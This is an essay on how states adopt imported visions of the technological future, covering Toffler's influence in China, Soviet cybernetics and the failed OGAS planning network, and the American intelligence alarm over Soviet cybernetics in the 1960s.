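# Imported Futurist Narratives in State Technology Strategy, from Soviet Cybernetics to AI

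## What an imported futurist narrative is and how its influence can be shown

On 9 October 1983 Zhao Ziyang, then premier of China, opened a conference of senior officials at the State Council, the country's cabinet, and told them about *The Third Wave* (1980) by the American futurist Alvin Toffler. The book divided history into three waves of change: farming, industry, and an emerging civilisation with new energy sources, production methods, and kinds of family and company. Zhao highlighted Toffler's suggestion that poor countries that had never fully industrialised might reach the latest stage by "an entirely new route". He called the global change the New Technological Revolution and told the officials to work out how China should respond.

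Governments have built technology programmes around such narratives several times. Soviet planners used cybernetics, an American theory of control, and Chile's government did the same in the early 1970s with the help of a British consultant. Officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing now have to assess artificial general intelligence, an idea that AI companies have done much to spread.

A futurist narrative is a story about where technology is taking society that leads its audience to a conclusion about what to do now. It is imported when a state adopts it from another country, or from companies and writers outside government. An imported narrative may be correct. The historian Julian Gewirtz coined the term "actionable futurism" for a vision of the future that leaders treat as requiring a response from the state. Most futurism does not become actionable in this sense, since most of its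 readers, including most of the millions who read Alvin Toffler, have no authority over government policy.

The academic concept closest to an imported futurist narrative is the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and technology as social institutions, introduced it in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They defined it as "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that appear in national technology projects (quoted in Nerlich 2015). In 2015 Jasanoff widened the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to deliver. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, explains that the new definition also covers companies, social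 movements and professional societies.

A futurist narrative can be the work of one author in one book, and many never gain the public and institutional backing that an imaginary needs. Hendriks and colleagues cite research on Swedish plans for removing carbon dioxide from the air, which had strong support from technical experts and some policymakers but failed to take hold in wider society. Visions also change when they cross borders. Britain, Portugal and Singapore all imported a model of innovation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Britain used it for a single cluster at Cambridge University, Portugal for a nationwide network to make up for a perceived lag, and Singapore for global alliances to offset its small size.

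### How a forecast can help to fulfil itself

An influential person announces that a technology is coming. Investors and ministries fund it, students choose to study it, and researchers cite the announcement in their grant applications. Rivals abroad hear of the new funding and match it. Some years later the technology is further along than it would have been without the announcement, which makes the forecast look shrewd.

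Sociologists of expectations have studied this loop since the 1990s. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described how an option becomes a promise, then a requirement, then something that others feel obliged to support. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) applies the idea to governments, arguing that a leader who has promised a great deal in public damages his reputation if he backs out. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) makes a similar point using the work of the historian Reinhart Koselleck, who held that once people stopped expecting the future to resemble the past, some political concepts came to both describe a future and rally people to bring it about.

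How far a forecast can make itself come true depends on what it predicts. Extra money can help fulfil a forecast about what a machine will be able to do, but only if somebody has a method that works. Belief can be nearly enough to fulfil a forecast about what other people will do. If a government thinks its rival is racing, it will speed up, and the rival will notice and do the same. Each will then have good evidence of a race, even if neither was racing at first.

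### Cybernetics and artificial general intelligence

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and organisations. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), took the name from the Greek word for steersman. He came to the subject during the war, while working on how to aim an anti-aircraft gun at the spot where a plane will be when the shell arrives. According to Peter Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the predictor Wiener designed with the engineer Julian Bigelow never worked very well, but the work persuaded both men that feedback was basic to purposeful action. A system with feedback measures the gap between its target and the actual result, and acts on that gap. A household thermostat opens the damper or sends more fuel to the burner when the room is colder than the setting, and cuts the fuel when the room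 is too warm, whatever made the room cold or warm. Wiener called this negative feedback, because it opposes what the system is already doing. A badly designed thermostat overcorrects and sends the temperature swinging up and down. Wiener compared this to the tremor of a patient with an injured cerebellum, whose hand swings past the cigarette he is reaching for.

Wiener also put the simplest case into an equation. A motor multiplies any signal by *A*, and the controller subtracts *λ* times the motor's output from the incoming command *X*, so the output is *X* × *A*/(1 + *λA*). With *λ* set at 1, a motor of strength 10 delivers 0.91*X* and a motor of strength 20 delivers 0.95*X*, so doubling the motor's strength changes the result by about five per cent. Engineers wanted feedback because it lets a system do its job even when its parts are uneven and the load varies. An economic planner with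 uneven factories might want it for the same reason. Wiener thought that communication held communities together, those of ants as well as people, and anthropologists and sociologists joined the engineers at the meetings on feedback that began in New York in 1946.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary enough to matter for policy, and the same system can meet one and fail another. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten domains with tests adapted from human psychology. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people in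 the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. Many of the definitions come from the companies that build the systems, as *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models already amount to a kind of AGI, and compares her company's model to its top software engineers. A government that makes AGI its goal, or its fear, is therefore using a term that its suppliers can redefine.

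### Four tests of influence

Showing that a story about the future changed what the state did is harder than showing that it was popular with officials. A convincing claim of influence should pass four tests.

Evidence that an imported narrative influenced a decision should include a dated contact between the narrative and someone with authority over that decision, before the decision was made. The contact can be a translation, a visit, a briefing or a name in a speech. A seminar among graduate students does not show that the narrative reached decision-makers.

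If a narrative influenced a strategy, official documents should use its terms, and more distinctive terms are stronger evidence. "Innovation" and "competitiveness" are not evidence, because ministries use them routinely. "Third Wave" in a planning paper strongly suggests that somebody involved had read Toffler. But officials also borrow fashionable words to promote plans they already have, in which case the narrative influenced only the wording.

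If a narrative influenced strategy, money or organisations should have followed, such as a budget line, a new office or a research programme with staff. A ministry can easily adopt new language, but funding a programme takes money from somebody who will object. It also matters whether the money was new, since ministries can simply rename old programmes.

The hardest test is to estimate what would probably have happened without the story. Three kinds of evidence can help. Plans made before officials encountered the story show what they already intended. Similar states that never encountered it show what ordinary commercial or military pressure would have produced. If the story's champion lost power, what happened to the programme afterwards is also informative. The answer is rarely a simple yes or no, because a story that had nothing to do with a programme's existence may still have doubled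 its size or led it to pursue the wrong machine.

A policy can follow contact with a futurist and use the futurist's vocabulary without being a result of the futurist's influence. In an invented example, the transport minister of a small trading country reads an American bestseller about the "frictionless economy" in March and has dinner with its author in April. In June she publishes a white paper that uses the phrase eleven times and announces an automated container port, which opens three years later. But the finance ministry had approved the port and its cranes two years before she read the book, because ships were queuing offshore. The country next door, where nobody in office had heard of the author, ordered the same cranes in the same year. The book changed the wording of the white paper, but the port would have been built without it. A historian who had only the white paper would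 wrongly credit the book with the port.

### What scholars have found in national AI strategies

Most research on AI strategies as visions puts its readers in roughly that historian's position. The best-known comparison, by Bareis and Katzenbach, covers China, the United States, France and Germany. They took any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 had labelled and published as an AI strategy, provided it contained some policy measures, and added an American document from 2021, after the change of administration. The fourteen items varied widely and included China's 2017 national AI plan, an American executive order, a speech by the French president Emmanuel Macron and a German high-technology strategy. They read all of them closely without sorting them by country, grouped the recurring themes, and asked how the themes fitted together into an argument. They paid less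 attention to the particular policies and sums of money.

The argument is much the same in every strategy. AI is inevitable, either as a break with all earlier history or as the latest in a line of great inventions. It is also necessary because rival nations are pursuing it and, in the German strategy's phrase, "the fast beat the slow". The outcome is uncertain, with much to hope for and much to fear, so national leaders must step in. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is not quite consistent, since it is unclear what leaders are supposed to steer if nothing can stop the technology. The argument still works as rhetoric because it frightens people and then offers them leaders who will take charge.

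The four governments described very different futures. The Germans wrote about manufacturing and about every citizen's self-determination. Macron invoked Descartes and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome". The Trump administration promised that free markets would empower the American worker. Chinese planners wanted AI to help keep society stable, partly by detecting "group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Bareis and Katzenbach conclude that governments help produce the futures they describe, and may lock themselves into them, by funding these visions and making rules to support them.

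The comparison shows less about causes than the conclusion suggests. All four governments told the story and spent money, but the counterfactual test needs a country that did not tell the story. Bareis and Katzenbach themselves begin with the rush into AI by Google, Facebook, Baidu and Alibaba, which could account for both the strategies and the spending. The documents also stop too early to show whether anyone got locked in, and Bareis and Katzenbach say only that lock-in might come "down the road".

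Shared wording is weak evidence too. One of the American documents quotes Donald Trump as saying in 2018 that the country was "on the verge of new technological revolutions". Zhao had used nearly the same phrase in 1983, but the similarity does not show that his speeches influenced the White House.

This kind of reading also cannot establish whether a story is true, since a state can import correct forecasts as well as wrong ones. Bareis and Katzenbach judged in 2021 that governments were helping to hype AI when they should have been assessing it soberly. Five years later, a company president can compare her model to her best engineers, and some of what looked like hype now looks like an early warning.

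Later studies have examined the people who supply the narratives. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two essays from late 2024 by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that both presented AGI as the next step in human history and their own kind of company as indispensable to it. He writes that close reading can show how a text is put together but not whether its audience believed it. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three rival accounts of AI risk using one manifesto-like text for each, and claim only that such narratives could enter policy-making. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues used a larger sample of 31 texts by technology commentators, but all were in English, and many were short and written for a general audience.

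Strategy papers and essays are good evidence for the vocabulary test and sometimes for funding. Showing contact, or what would have happened without the narrative, requires minutes, letters, early drafts, and budgets from the years before the narrative arrived. Historians have had decades to look for such records of the Soviet, Chilean, Chinese and Japanese programmes, but few scholars of imaginaries have done the same. Fewer than ten of the 306 articles that Hendriks and colleagues reviewed deal with historical cases. Most of the equivalent records for today's AGI policies are still closed, in ministries and companies, so judgments about those policies have to be more tentative.

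## Cybernetics and the planned computer network in the Soviet Union

In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists denounced cybernetics, the science of control through feedback that Norbert Wiener had founded in the United States. By 1961 the Communist Party was promoting it as a tool for building communism, and in 1964 a mathematician from Kiev gave the government a plan for a national computer network to help run the whole economy. The government never built the network. Surviving letters, memoirs and decrees document most of the story, but historians still disagree about why the plan failed.

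### From pseudoscience to official science

In 1950 the leading literary newspaper *Literaturnaya gazeta* described Wiener as one of the "charlatans and obscurantists" whom capitalists put in the place of real scientists. The same year, the journalist Boris Agapov mocked him as "already old (although still brisk), very fleshy" and a cigar smoker. Research libraries then removed Wiener's *Cybernetics* from general circulation, and apparently only secret military libraries kept it. The 1954 edition of a concise philosophical dictionary defined cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" through which capitalists hoped to replace thinking workers with machines. In *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, the media historian Benjamin Peters (2012) collected these attacks and concluded that they had little to do with cybernetics itself. The writers were attacking American thought in general. Geneticists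 fared far worse, and no direct evidence connects Stalin to the campaign.

Soviet engineers were building computers all the while. *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) quotes Mikhail Lavrent'ev, the director of the main computing institute in Moscow, telling his staff in September 1950 that they were ten to fifteen years behind the Americans and had five years to catch up. Two years later a Party organiser at the same institute told them to weed "metaphysics and idealism" out of mathematics. Scientists had to overtake Western science while condemning it. The computer engineers presented their machines as calculators and avoided Wiener's comparisons between computers and brains. That kept them safe, but it also confined computers to mathematical physics and ruled out models of living things or of society. Work on nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defence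 took up most of the machines in any case. In 1954, the year of the dictionary entry, the engineer-admiral Aksel Berg wrote in *Izvestia* that electronic computing was critical to Soviet defence. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, the *New York Times* summarised his article.

The rehabilitation of cybernetics began in 1952, when Anatoly Kitov, a young military engineer, found the only copy of *Cybernetics* in the secret library of the design bureau where he was studying uses for computers. He read it and decided that the newspapers were wrong about it. He went to his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, who told him to write an article and then recruited a third author, Sergei Sobolev. Sobolev was a deputy director of the institute that had helped to build the Soviet atomic bomb, so he would be hard to denounce. The editors of *Voprosy filosofii*, a philosophy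 journal that had been printing attacks on cybernetics, agreed to publish the article if the Party did not object. Party officials told the three men that attitudes would have to change but could not change overnight, and advised them to give some public lectures first. They lectured through 1953 and 1954, and the article appeared in August 1955, more than two years after Stalin's death.

Peters shows how much the article changed an American theory to make it acceptable. Wiener's "feedback mechanism" became "the theory of feedback", and the word "theory" appeared six times in the article's definition of cybernetics, perhaps because Soviet readers associated America with crude pragmatism. Wiener had based his comparisons on self-correcting machines such as gun-aiming devices, but the article based its comparisons on the computer, and *kibernetika* is still nearly a synonym for computing in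 Russian. The article linked his account of the brain to the conditioned reflexes of Ivan Pavlov, whom no Soviet critic could attack. It presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism who feared that robots would replace common workers, and quoted a single remark of his, that "information is information, not matter and not energy", in a way that made him sound like a Marxist materialist.

They also suggested that reactionaries abroad might have organised the hostile interpretation of cybernetics to slow Soviet science down. The philosopher Ernest Kolman, a Stalinist with a long record of denouncing mathematicians, argued in a companion article and in lectures that the enemy would hardly pay for institutes and congresses on an empty subject. He also gave cybernetics a respectable Russian ancestry and left out most of its Western contributors.

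Cybernetics appealed to Soviet officials because it was a general science of controlling complicated systems by moving information around, which they were already trying to do. The Party collected information on everybody, censored what people read and set targets for every factory. Peters suggests that cybernetics offered the degree of control Stalin had wanted without the terror he had used to get it. Scientists, by contrast, liked it because its mathematics seemed free of politics and gave them a language that ideologists could not easily police. Officials and scientists could support the same research programme, at least until they had to decide who would control the computers.

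The state then gave cybernetics money and official posts. In 1959 it set up a Council for Cybernetics under Berg, and Wiener visited in June 1960. From 1961 Berg published a series of volumes titled *Cybernetics—in the Service of Communism*. At the Party's Twenty-Second Congress that year, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called for cybernetics and computers in "production, research work, drafting and designing, planning, accounting, statistics, and management". Such statements soon alarmed American intelligence officers.

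The word "cybernetics" then spread so widely that it lost most of its meaning. By 1967 the Council's sections included chemistry, transport, psychology and justice. Researchers in fields that Stalin's ideologists had suppressed, such as structural linguistics, used titles like "cybernetic linguistics" to protect their work. One biologist even used the word for a mix-up, describing a letter put in the wrong envelope to Lyapunov as a "complete cybernetics".

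Cybernetics clearly influenced what Soviet scientists said and how the Academy of Sciences organised them, but it had much less effect on whether computers were built. The armed forces wanted computers before any official praised Wiener, and would have kept buying them without cybernetics. After 1955, scientists could safely propose a wider range of uses for the machines, including planning and management, which computer engineers had avoided. Kitov was among the first to take advantage of this change.

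### The design of OGAS

In January 1959 Kitov wrote to Khrushchev urging the use of computers in the economy. The letter reached Leonid Brezhnev, then one of Khrushchev's lieutenants. According to Malinovsky (2010), in *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, it led to a commission under Berg, whose proposal to speed up computer production won approval. That autumn Kitov proposed linking the Ministry of Defence's powerful computing centres in a single network to serve both the armed forces and the civilian economy. His report also sharply criticised the ministry. After what Mamali (2017), in *Benjamin Peters, How Not to Network a Nation*, calls a show trial, the Party expelled him and he lost his post.

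Viktor Glushkov, an algebraist, took up the idea. He had moved to Kiev in 1956 to run a computing laboratory, which he turned into the Institute of Cybernetics. The fullest account of his project is one he dictated to his daughter in January 1982, in the last weeks of his life, and his colleague Boris Malinovsky published it. The account is one-sided, since Glushkov had failed to win approval for the project and believed that the American Central Intelligence Agency had somehow misled the Soviet leadership into rejecting it. It is more reliable on what he designed and what officials did with it than on their reasons.

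In November 1962 Alexei Kosygin, then a deputy premier, asked Glushkov to work out a computerised system for managing the economy and made him chairman of a commission with the right to enter any ministry or factory. Glushkov spent a week at the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, and more time at Gosplan, the state planning committee. In 1963 alone he visited at least a hundred factories, mines and farms. He found statisticians and planners using mechanical calculators of a 1939 type.

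The economist Vasily Nemchinov already had a plan for large state computing centres in Moscow, Kiev, Novosibirsk and other cities, where economists would bring their problems and wait for the results. This plan is probably the closest guide to what the state would have built without Glushkov. Glushkov's laboratory had been processing data sent by radio from a research ship in the Atlantic, so he saw no need for economists to travel to the centres.

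His draft, the Unified State Network of Computing Centres, had two levels. The lower level consisted of about 20,000 local centres in large enterprises, in ministries and at hubs serving groups of small enterprises. They would record output, stocks, deliveries and other data at the source. The upper level consisted of about a hundred main centres in the big industrial cities, joined by broadband channels fast enough to copy a magnetic tape in Vladivostok directly onto one in Moscow. (Elsewhere Malinovsky gives two hundred regional centres and ten thousand local ones.) The main centres would exchange messages without a dedicated line for each conversation. The records would form a shared data bank, and an authorised user anywhere in the network could look up any item in it after an automatic identity check.

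The network was meant to support a new way of planning, and the whole scheme came to be called OGAS, short for All-State Automated System. Until then, factories had sent their figures to Moscow through their ministries, and each office along the way added them up and adjusted them. Glushkov wanted planners to see the original records and feed them continuously into mathematical models of the economy, so that they could recalculate a plan when something changed. He also wanted to replace cash with electronic payments, but he left that out on the advice of Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who thought it needlessly controversial. Mamali stresses another proposal, for the state to keep a file on every worker.

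Glushkov estimated that the network would cost 20 billion rubles over three five-year plans. He expected the first stage to cost 5 billion and return more than that within the same five years, and the total return to reach at least 100 billion after fifteen years. Nobody can now check his estimates, because officials removed the economic part of the design and burned it as too secret to keep. He told Kosygin that the project was more complicated than the space and nuclear programmes combined, and that it would work only if the state organised and funded it in the same way.

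### One order for steel

The models are lost, but the general scheme is clear enough to illustrate with an invented order. A tractor factory in Kharkov has to build 2,000 tractors next year. Each takes 0.6 tonnes of sheet steel, so the factory needs 1,200 tonnes. It has 200 tonnes in its warehouse and has to order the other 1,000.

Under the old system the director asks for 1,500, because he expects officials to cut his request and would rather have spare steel than stop the line. His ministry adds his request to those of its other factories, trims the total and sends it to Gosplan. There the metals staff draw up a "material balance", which compares the steel the country expects to have with the amount requested. The requests exceed the supply, so the staff cut them again and tell the steel ministry to produce more.

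Making steel uses up steel. Suppose each tonne takes 0.1 tonnes of steel, in worn-out rollers and machinery, and 0.8 tonnes of coal, and each tonne of coal takes 0.02 tonnes of steel for rails and pit props. To deliver 1,000 tonnes to the tractor factory, the mills need another 100 tonnes for themselves and the mines need 16. Making those 116 tonnes takes about 13 more, and so on in smaller and smaller rounds. The total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.116), or about 1,131 tonnes of steel, plus 905 tonnes of coal. Clerks with mechanical calculators, balancing thousands of products against each other, have time for a round or two at most, and the amounts they leave out cause shortages during the year.

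The factory eventually gets permission to buy 900 tonnes from a particular mill. The mill's target is in tonnes, so it has been rolling thick plate, which takes less time per tonne, and it is behind on thin sheet. The director sends a *tolkach*, or "pusher", who gets most of the steel. In Mamali's summary of Peters, these fixers got things done outside the plan without challenging it.

Under OGAS, the factory's computing centre would calculate the 1,000-tonne figure from its records of the tractor programme, the steel needed per tractor and the warehouse stock. The main centres would repeat the steel and coal calculations until the numbers stopped changing, search the data bank for a mill with free time on its sheet line, and send Gosplan a proposal to approve. If a furnace failed in March, the mill's centre would report it, and the planners could move the order before the factory ran short.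 The factory would no longer submit a request for the ministry to trim, and the Central Statistical Administration would lose its place as the main source of the government's figures. The system would still depend on the factory honestly recording the 200 tonnes in its warehouse.

### How officials cut the project down

Glushkov presented the project to the government in June 1964, after its economic part had been removed. Khrushchev's fall from power that October might have ended a scheme so close to his 1961 speech, but Glushkov's sponsor, Kosygin, became premier. In November the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the cabinet's inner body, considered the project. Vadim Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, objected that Lenin had initiated his organisation and that it was coping perfectly well. The ministers gave the project to the Administration to rework.

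His staff spent two years on the project. They studied two distant offices, one in Arkhangelsk and one in Nukus in Central Asia, counted the documents that came in, multiplied by a fixed number of operations and concluded that computers there would need to perform 2,000 operations a second. A new commission rejected the result because it contained many statistics but no planning. Gosplan took over in 1966. By 1968 it had produced no design, only a draft decree under which each ministry would build a system for its own branch of industry and all the systems would merge at the end.

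Meanwhile, Evsei Liberman and other economists proposed to Kosygin a cheaper reform that would give enterprises more freedom and judge them by profit. As Glushkov recalled, they argued that it would cost no more than the paper for the decree. That was attractive compared with 20 billion rubles for the network, and the government adopted a version of the reform in 1965.

At the end of the 1960s Soviet leaders learned that the Americans were about to connect computers in different cities through ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Defense Department. They reconsidered a Soviet network, and another commission met. This time Glushkov concentrated on organisation. He wanted a State Committee for the Improvement of Management (Goskomupr), with ten to fifteen research institutes under it. Unlike Sergei Korolev and Igor Kurchatov, who had run the rocket and atomic bomb programmes, he had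 no sponsor in the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, who could settle disputes between ministries. He won over every member of the commission except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

The Politburo decided on Glushkov's system in the autumn of 1970. Brezhnev, by now the Party leader, was in Baku, and Kosygin was in Cairo for President Nasser's funeral. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched on music whenever a hen laid an egg, and said that the country should automate its poultry farms before attempting anything as ambitious as Glushkov's system. The meeting adopted a counterproposal. It reduced the proposed Goskomupr to a department of the existing State Committee for Science and Technology and provided for a network of computing centres, but without economic models to run on it. Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, conceded that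 this might be a mistake. Glushkov replied that economic trouble would force them to reconsider in the second half of the 1970s. Two years later he learned that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the Party's Central Committee would use Goskomupr to supervise him.

The Ukrainian Party leader advised Glushkov to stick to factories, where he had already had some success. The director of a television factory in Lvov had promised his full support in 1965, and a team of fifteen had a management system working there within two years. A second system, for a radio plant at Kuntsevo near Moscow, was supposed to become the standard for 600 other plants in nine ministries. Glushkov recalls in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* that ministries that already had their own systems did not want to give them up, so they attached the Kuntsevo name to them. He says only one ministry really adopted the standard,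 and it had started late and had little to lose. According to an MIT Press text reproduced in P2P Foundation's *OGAS*, the project had broken up by the 1980s into local factory systems that could not exchange data.

### Why it failed

Peters blames the failure of the planned network on competition among Soviet institutions. In the abstract of his conference paper *The Soviet Internet* (2016), he sets aside censorship as an explanation, and also technological backwardness, because the Soviet armed forces had working computer networks. Ministries were parts of one hierarchy on paper, but in practice they were rivals with their own budgets and staff and, as he told CaMP Anthropology, were free to resist reforms that threatened them. In the introduction to his book, part of which e-flux published, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists."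 The Americans had a state agency that paid for ARPANET and researchers who cooperated on it.

Most of the events fit the explanation that institutional self-interest blocked the network. Starovsky's organisation, the official source of figures, had the most to lose, and it held up the project with two years of counting. Garbuzov objected to a new committee with authority over the ministries. The Kuntsevo standard took hold only where it faced no rival system. The comparison with ARPANET is weaker, because ARPANET began as a way for scientists to share a few research computers, and nobody expected it to plan steel production. A fairer comparison would be an American attempt to put all the country's companies on one accounting system, which would surely have met resistance too. The hardware was also somewhat less ready than one might assume from the military networks. Glushkov complained that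 in the mid-1960s Soviet industry made only scientific computers and that nobody was developing machines for economic work.

Gerovitch puts more weight on power over information. His article *InterNyet* (2008), whose abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Union Did Not Build a Nationwide Computer Network*, follows the proposals through the offices that debated and rewrote them, and looks at how users transform a technology. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes him as writing that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". The best evidence for his argument is that in 1964 and again in 1970 officials kept the computing centres but removed the economic models, the part of the proposals that would have changed who made decisions. The ministries then used computers to tighten control over their own branches.

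Both historians would accept most of the same facts, but they differ over what a powerful sponsor could have done. If rivalry was the problem, a Politburo member with Korolev's sort of authority might have forced the ministries to cooperate. In Hutchings's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters*, Peters is reluctant to call any such failure inevitable. If Gerovitch is right, the sponsor would have got a network, but the ministries would have kept giving it whatever information suited them. The Kuntsevo standard supports Gerovitch's explanation, because ministries ordered to adopt it did so in name only.

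An older argument holds that neither a sponsor nor a computer could have solved the planners' problem. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without markets in machinery and materials, planners would have no real prices for them and so could not tell which of many possible plans wasted least. Friedrich Hayek added in 1945 that much of what a planner needs to know is scattered among people on the spot and often never written down.

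Part of this is arithmetic, which can be tested by scaling up the steel example. If *x* is the list of total outputs, *d* the final demands and *A* the table of how much of each product is used to make every other, a consistent plan satisfies *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Solving that directly for *n* products takes roughly ⅔*n*³ operations. A good Soviet computer of the late 1960s did about a million operations a second, so it would have needed about a week for 10,000 products and some 20,000 years for a million. But most products use only a few others. If each of a million products needs a hundred inputs, one round of the steel calculation takes about 200 million operations, or a few minutes, and thirty rounds take under two hours, though reading that much data from tape would have taken longer. Computing a consistent plan was therefore feasible on the machines of the time, or nearly so. Finding the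 best plan is far harder, but the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had shown that an optimal plan generates its own prices, which in principle answers some of Mises's objection.

Hayek's point about knowledge holds up better here. The *tolkachi* existed because official figures did not describe what factories had or needed. A military network could succeed because everyone on it wanted to find the same aircraft, but an economic network would have relied on figures from factories whose directors gained by misreporting them.

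None of this can explain the decisions of 1964 and 1970, since the opponents whose words survive did not argue that planning was impossible. Starovsky thought his organisation already did it well enough. The rivalry Peters describes best explains why the Soviet Union never built OGAS. Hayek's and Gerovitch's arguments better explain what would have happened if it had. The network would probably have worked and computed consistent plans every night, but from stock figures that left out the director's 200 tonnes of steel.

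## American alarm over Soviet cybernetics

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a new programme that listed cybernetics among the sciences that would build communism. Newspapers began to call computers "machines of communism". The next year Admiral Berg wrote that the machines would "solve the problem of continuous optimal planning and control". Berg and his colleagues were mostly trying to persuade their own government, but American intelligence officers also read their writing.

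Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) traces the American reaction through White House papers. The worry began slightly before the Party Congress. In August 1961 the CIA's research staff on international communism wrote that the Soviets were ready to apply cybernetic control to "the shaping of society as a whole". The agency set up a special branch to study the subject, and John J. Ford led its task force.

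### From a private talk to the president

On 15 October 1962 Ford gave an informal talk at the house of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The guests included Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. Ford told them that the Soviet Union was committed to "a fundamentally cybernetic strategy in the construction of communism". News of Soviet missiles in Cuba arrived before he finished.

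The guests still wanted to hear more. Two days later, with the missile crisis under way, Ford sent a summary to Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and special assistant to the president. Ford wrote as a private citizen because the CIA had no official position on Soviet cybernetics. He argued that the communist countries had a common programme, while the United States had "neither a program, nor a philosophy" for using cybernetics to reach national goals.

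On 20 October Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy that an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviets "a tremendous advantage". He thought "by 1970 the USSR may have a radically new production technology", with self-teaching computers running whole groups of industries through feedback control. If Americans kept neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished". Kosygin did not ask Glushkov to work on the Soviet system until the following month.

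Schlesinger took the matter to the president in November. Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel and "take a look at what we're doing compared to what they're doing". Wiesner knew the field well, since he had run the electrical engineering department at MIT and regarded Norbert Wiener as his mentor. The biophysicist Walter Rosenblith chaired the panel, which included the psychologist George Miller, the mathematician John Tukey, the computer scientist Willis Ware and the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow.

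On 1 November, twelve days after Schlesinger's memo, Arrow wrote to Walter Heller, Kennedy's chief economic adviser, that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than the operations research American corporations were collectively doing. The Soviets collected a great deal of economic data, but "nobody has really been able to figure out how to make good use" of it. He also doubted that computers would stabilize the American economy, and suspected that they might serve only as "a mystical symbol of accuracy".

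The panel met several times in 1963 and stopped after Kennedy's assassination and Wiesner's resignation. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence who took part in its work, recalled that the members had reported that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". He added that they had been too honest for their own good, because calling the Soviet programme dangerous would have brought American AI research all the money it could use for years. American computer scientists faced much the same temptation in the 1980s, when Japan announced its Fifth Generation project.

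Wiesner thought a "cybernetics gap" was "ridiculous in the extreme", but he sponsored the research of George Paloczi-Horvath, a Hungarian émigré who had sent him a manuscript predicting that Americans would soon worry about a "computer-gap" as they had worried about a missile gap. In 1964, after leaving office, Wiesner went to the Soviet Union to look for the results of what he called its "cybernetics binge", and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

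### The CIA's reports and the computers that existed

The CIA's analysts continued their work despite the panel. In February 1964 they sent a secret report to about a hundred people across the government, including officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and NASA. They wrote that Soviet architects and engineers were designing the Moscow centre of an automated economic information system, and that its site had already been chosen. In 1965 the analysts expected regional computing centres to be connected by 1967.

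In July 1964 the agency also finished *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, which its online catalogue lists at 67 pages (CIA 1964). The analysts judged that Soviet research was "about as advanced" as American work and would probably progress at least as fast. They said they had relied chiefly on published Soviet literature, much of it about what machines might one day do. A long passage describes a June 1962 conference in Moscow where about a thousand specialists debated whether a machine could think. Glushkov argued there that a machine could become cleverer than one person, or even a group, but never than human society as a whole. The analysts took the openness of such debates as a sign of how much the regime valued the research.

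The fullest inventory is the CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965*, issued on 3 October 1966. *Major Developments* lists 350 computing centres in the Soviet Union, up from 240 a year earlier, and says some might become nodes in a nationwide "Unified Information Network". A footnote says the additional 110 were "built or identified" during the year, so part of the growth may have come from better intelligence. Glushkov's draft had called for about 20,000 centres.

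The other figures are also less impressive on a closer reading. The analysts reported that the number of cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled, with new ones in six cities, but those in Yerevan and Baku were reorganised computing centres. The best new computer, the BESM-6, could do up to a million operations a second, but its input and output units matched American equipment that had been on sale for six years. The analysts expected Soviet industry to take some years to make the design widely available. In artificial intelligence, one of the year's achievements was a computer that could tell squares, circles and triangles apart. The agency had found near parity in the field in 1964, but the analysts now called the Soviets "late-comers" to programs that search for solutions by rules of thumb.

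Soviet officials announced in March 1965 that they would install computers at 119 plants within two years. CIA analysts described three control systems for steelworks that they said were working or due to start soon. They also reported the impressions of Americans who had attended a Soviet conference on automatic control that September. These visitors thought that most Soviet computer control was still at the planning stage or consisted of computers that gave information to human operators. They saw no general move to closed-loop control, in which the computer adjusts the machinery itself. Schlesinger had feared that the Soviets would have closed-loop control across whole industries by 1970.

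The analysts contradicted themselves about the network. In their summary they wrote that the Soviets were "still at an early stage" of research and development, but later in the document they listed the network among systems "known to be under construction". They had some basis for the later claim, since they cited a March 1966 *Izvestia* notice of a decree on a state network of computing centres. But nobody was building one, and Gosplan still had no design in 1968.

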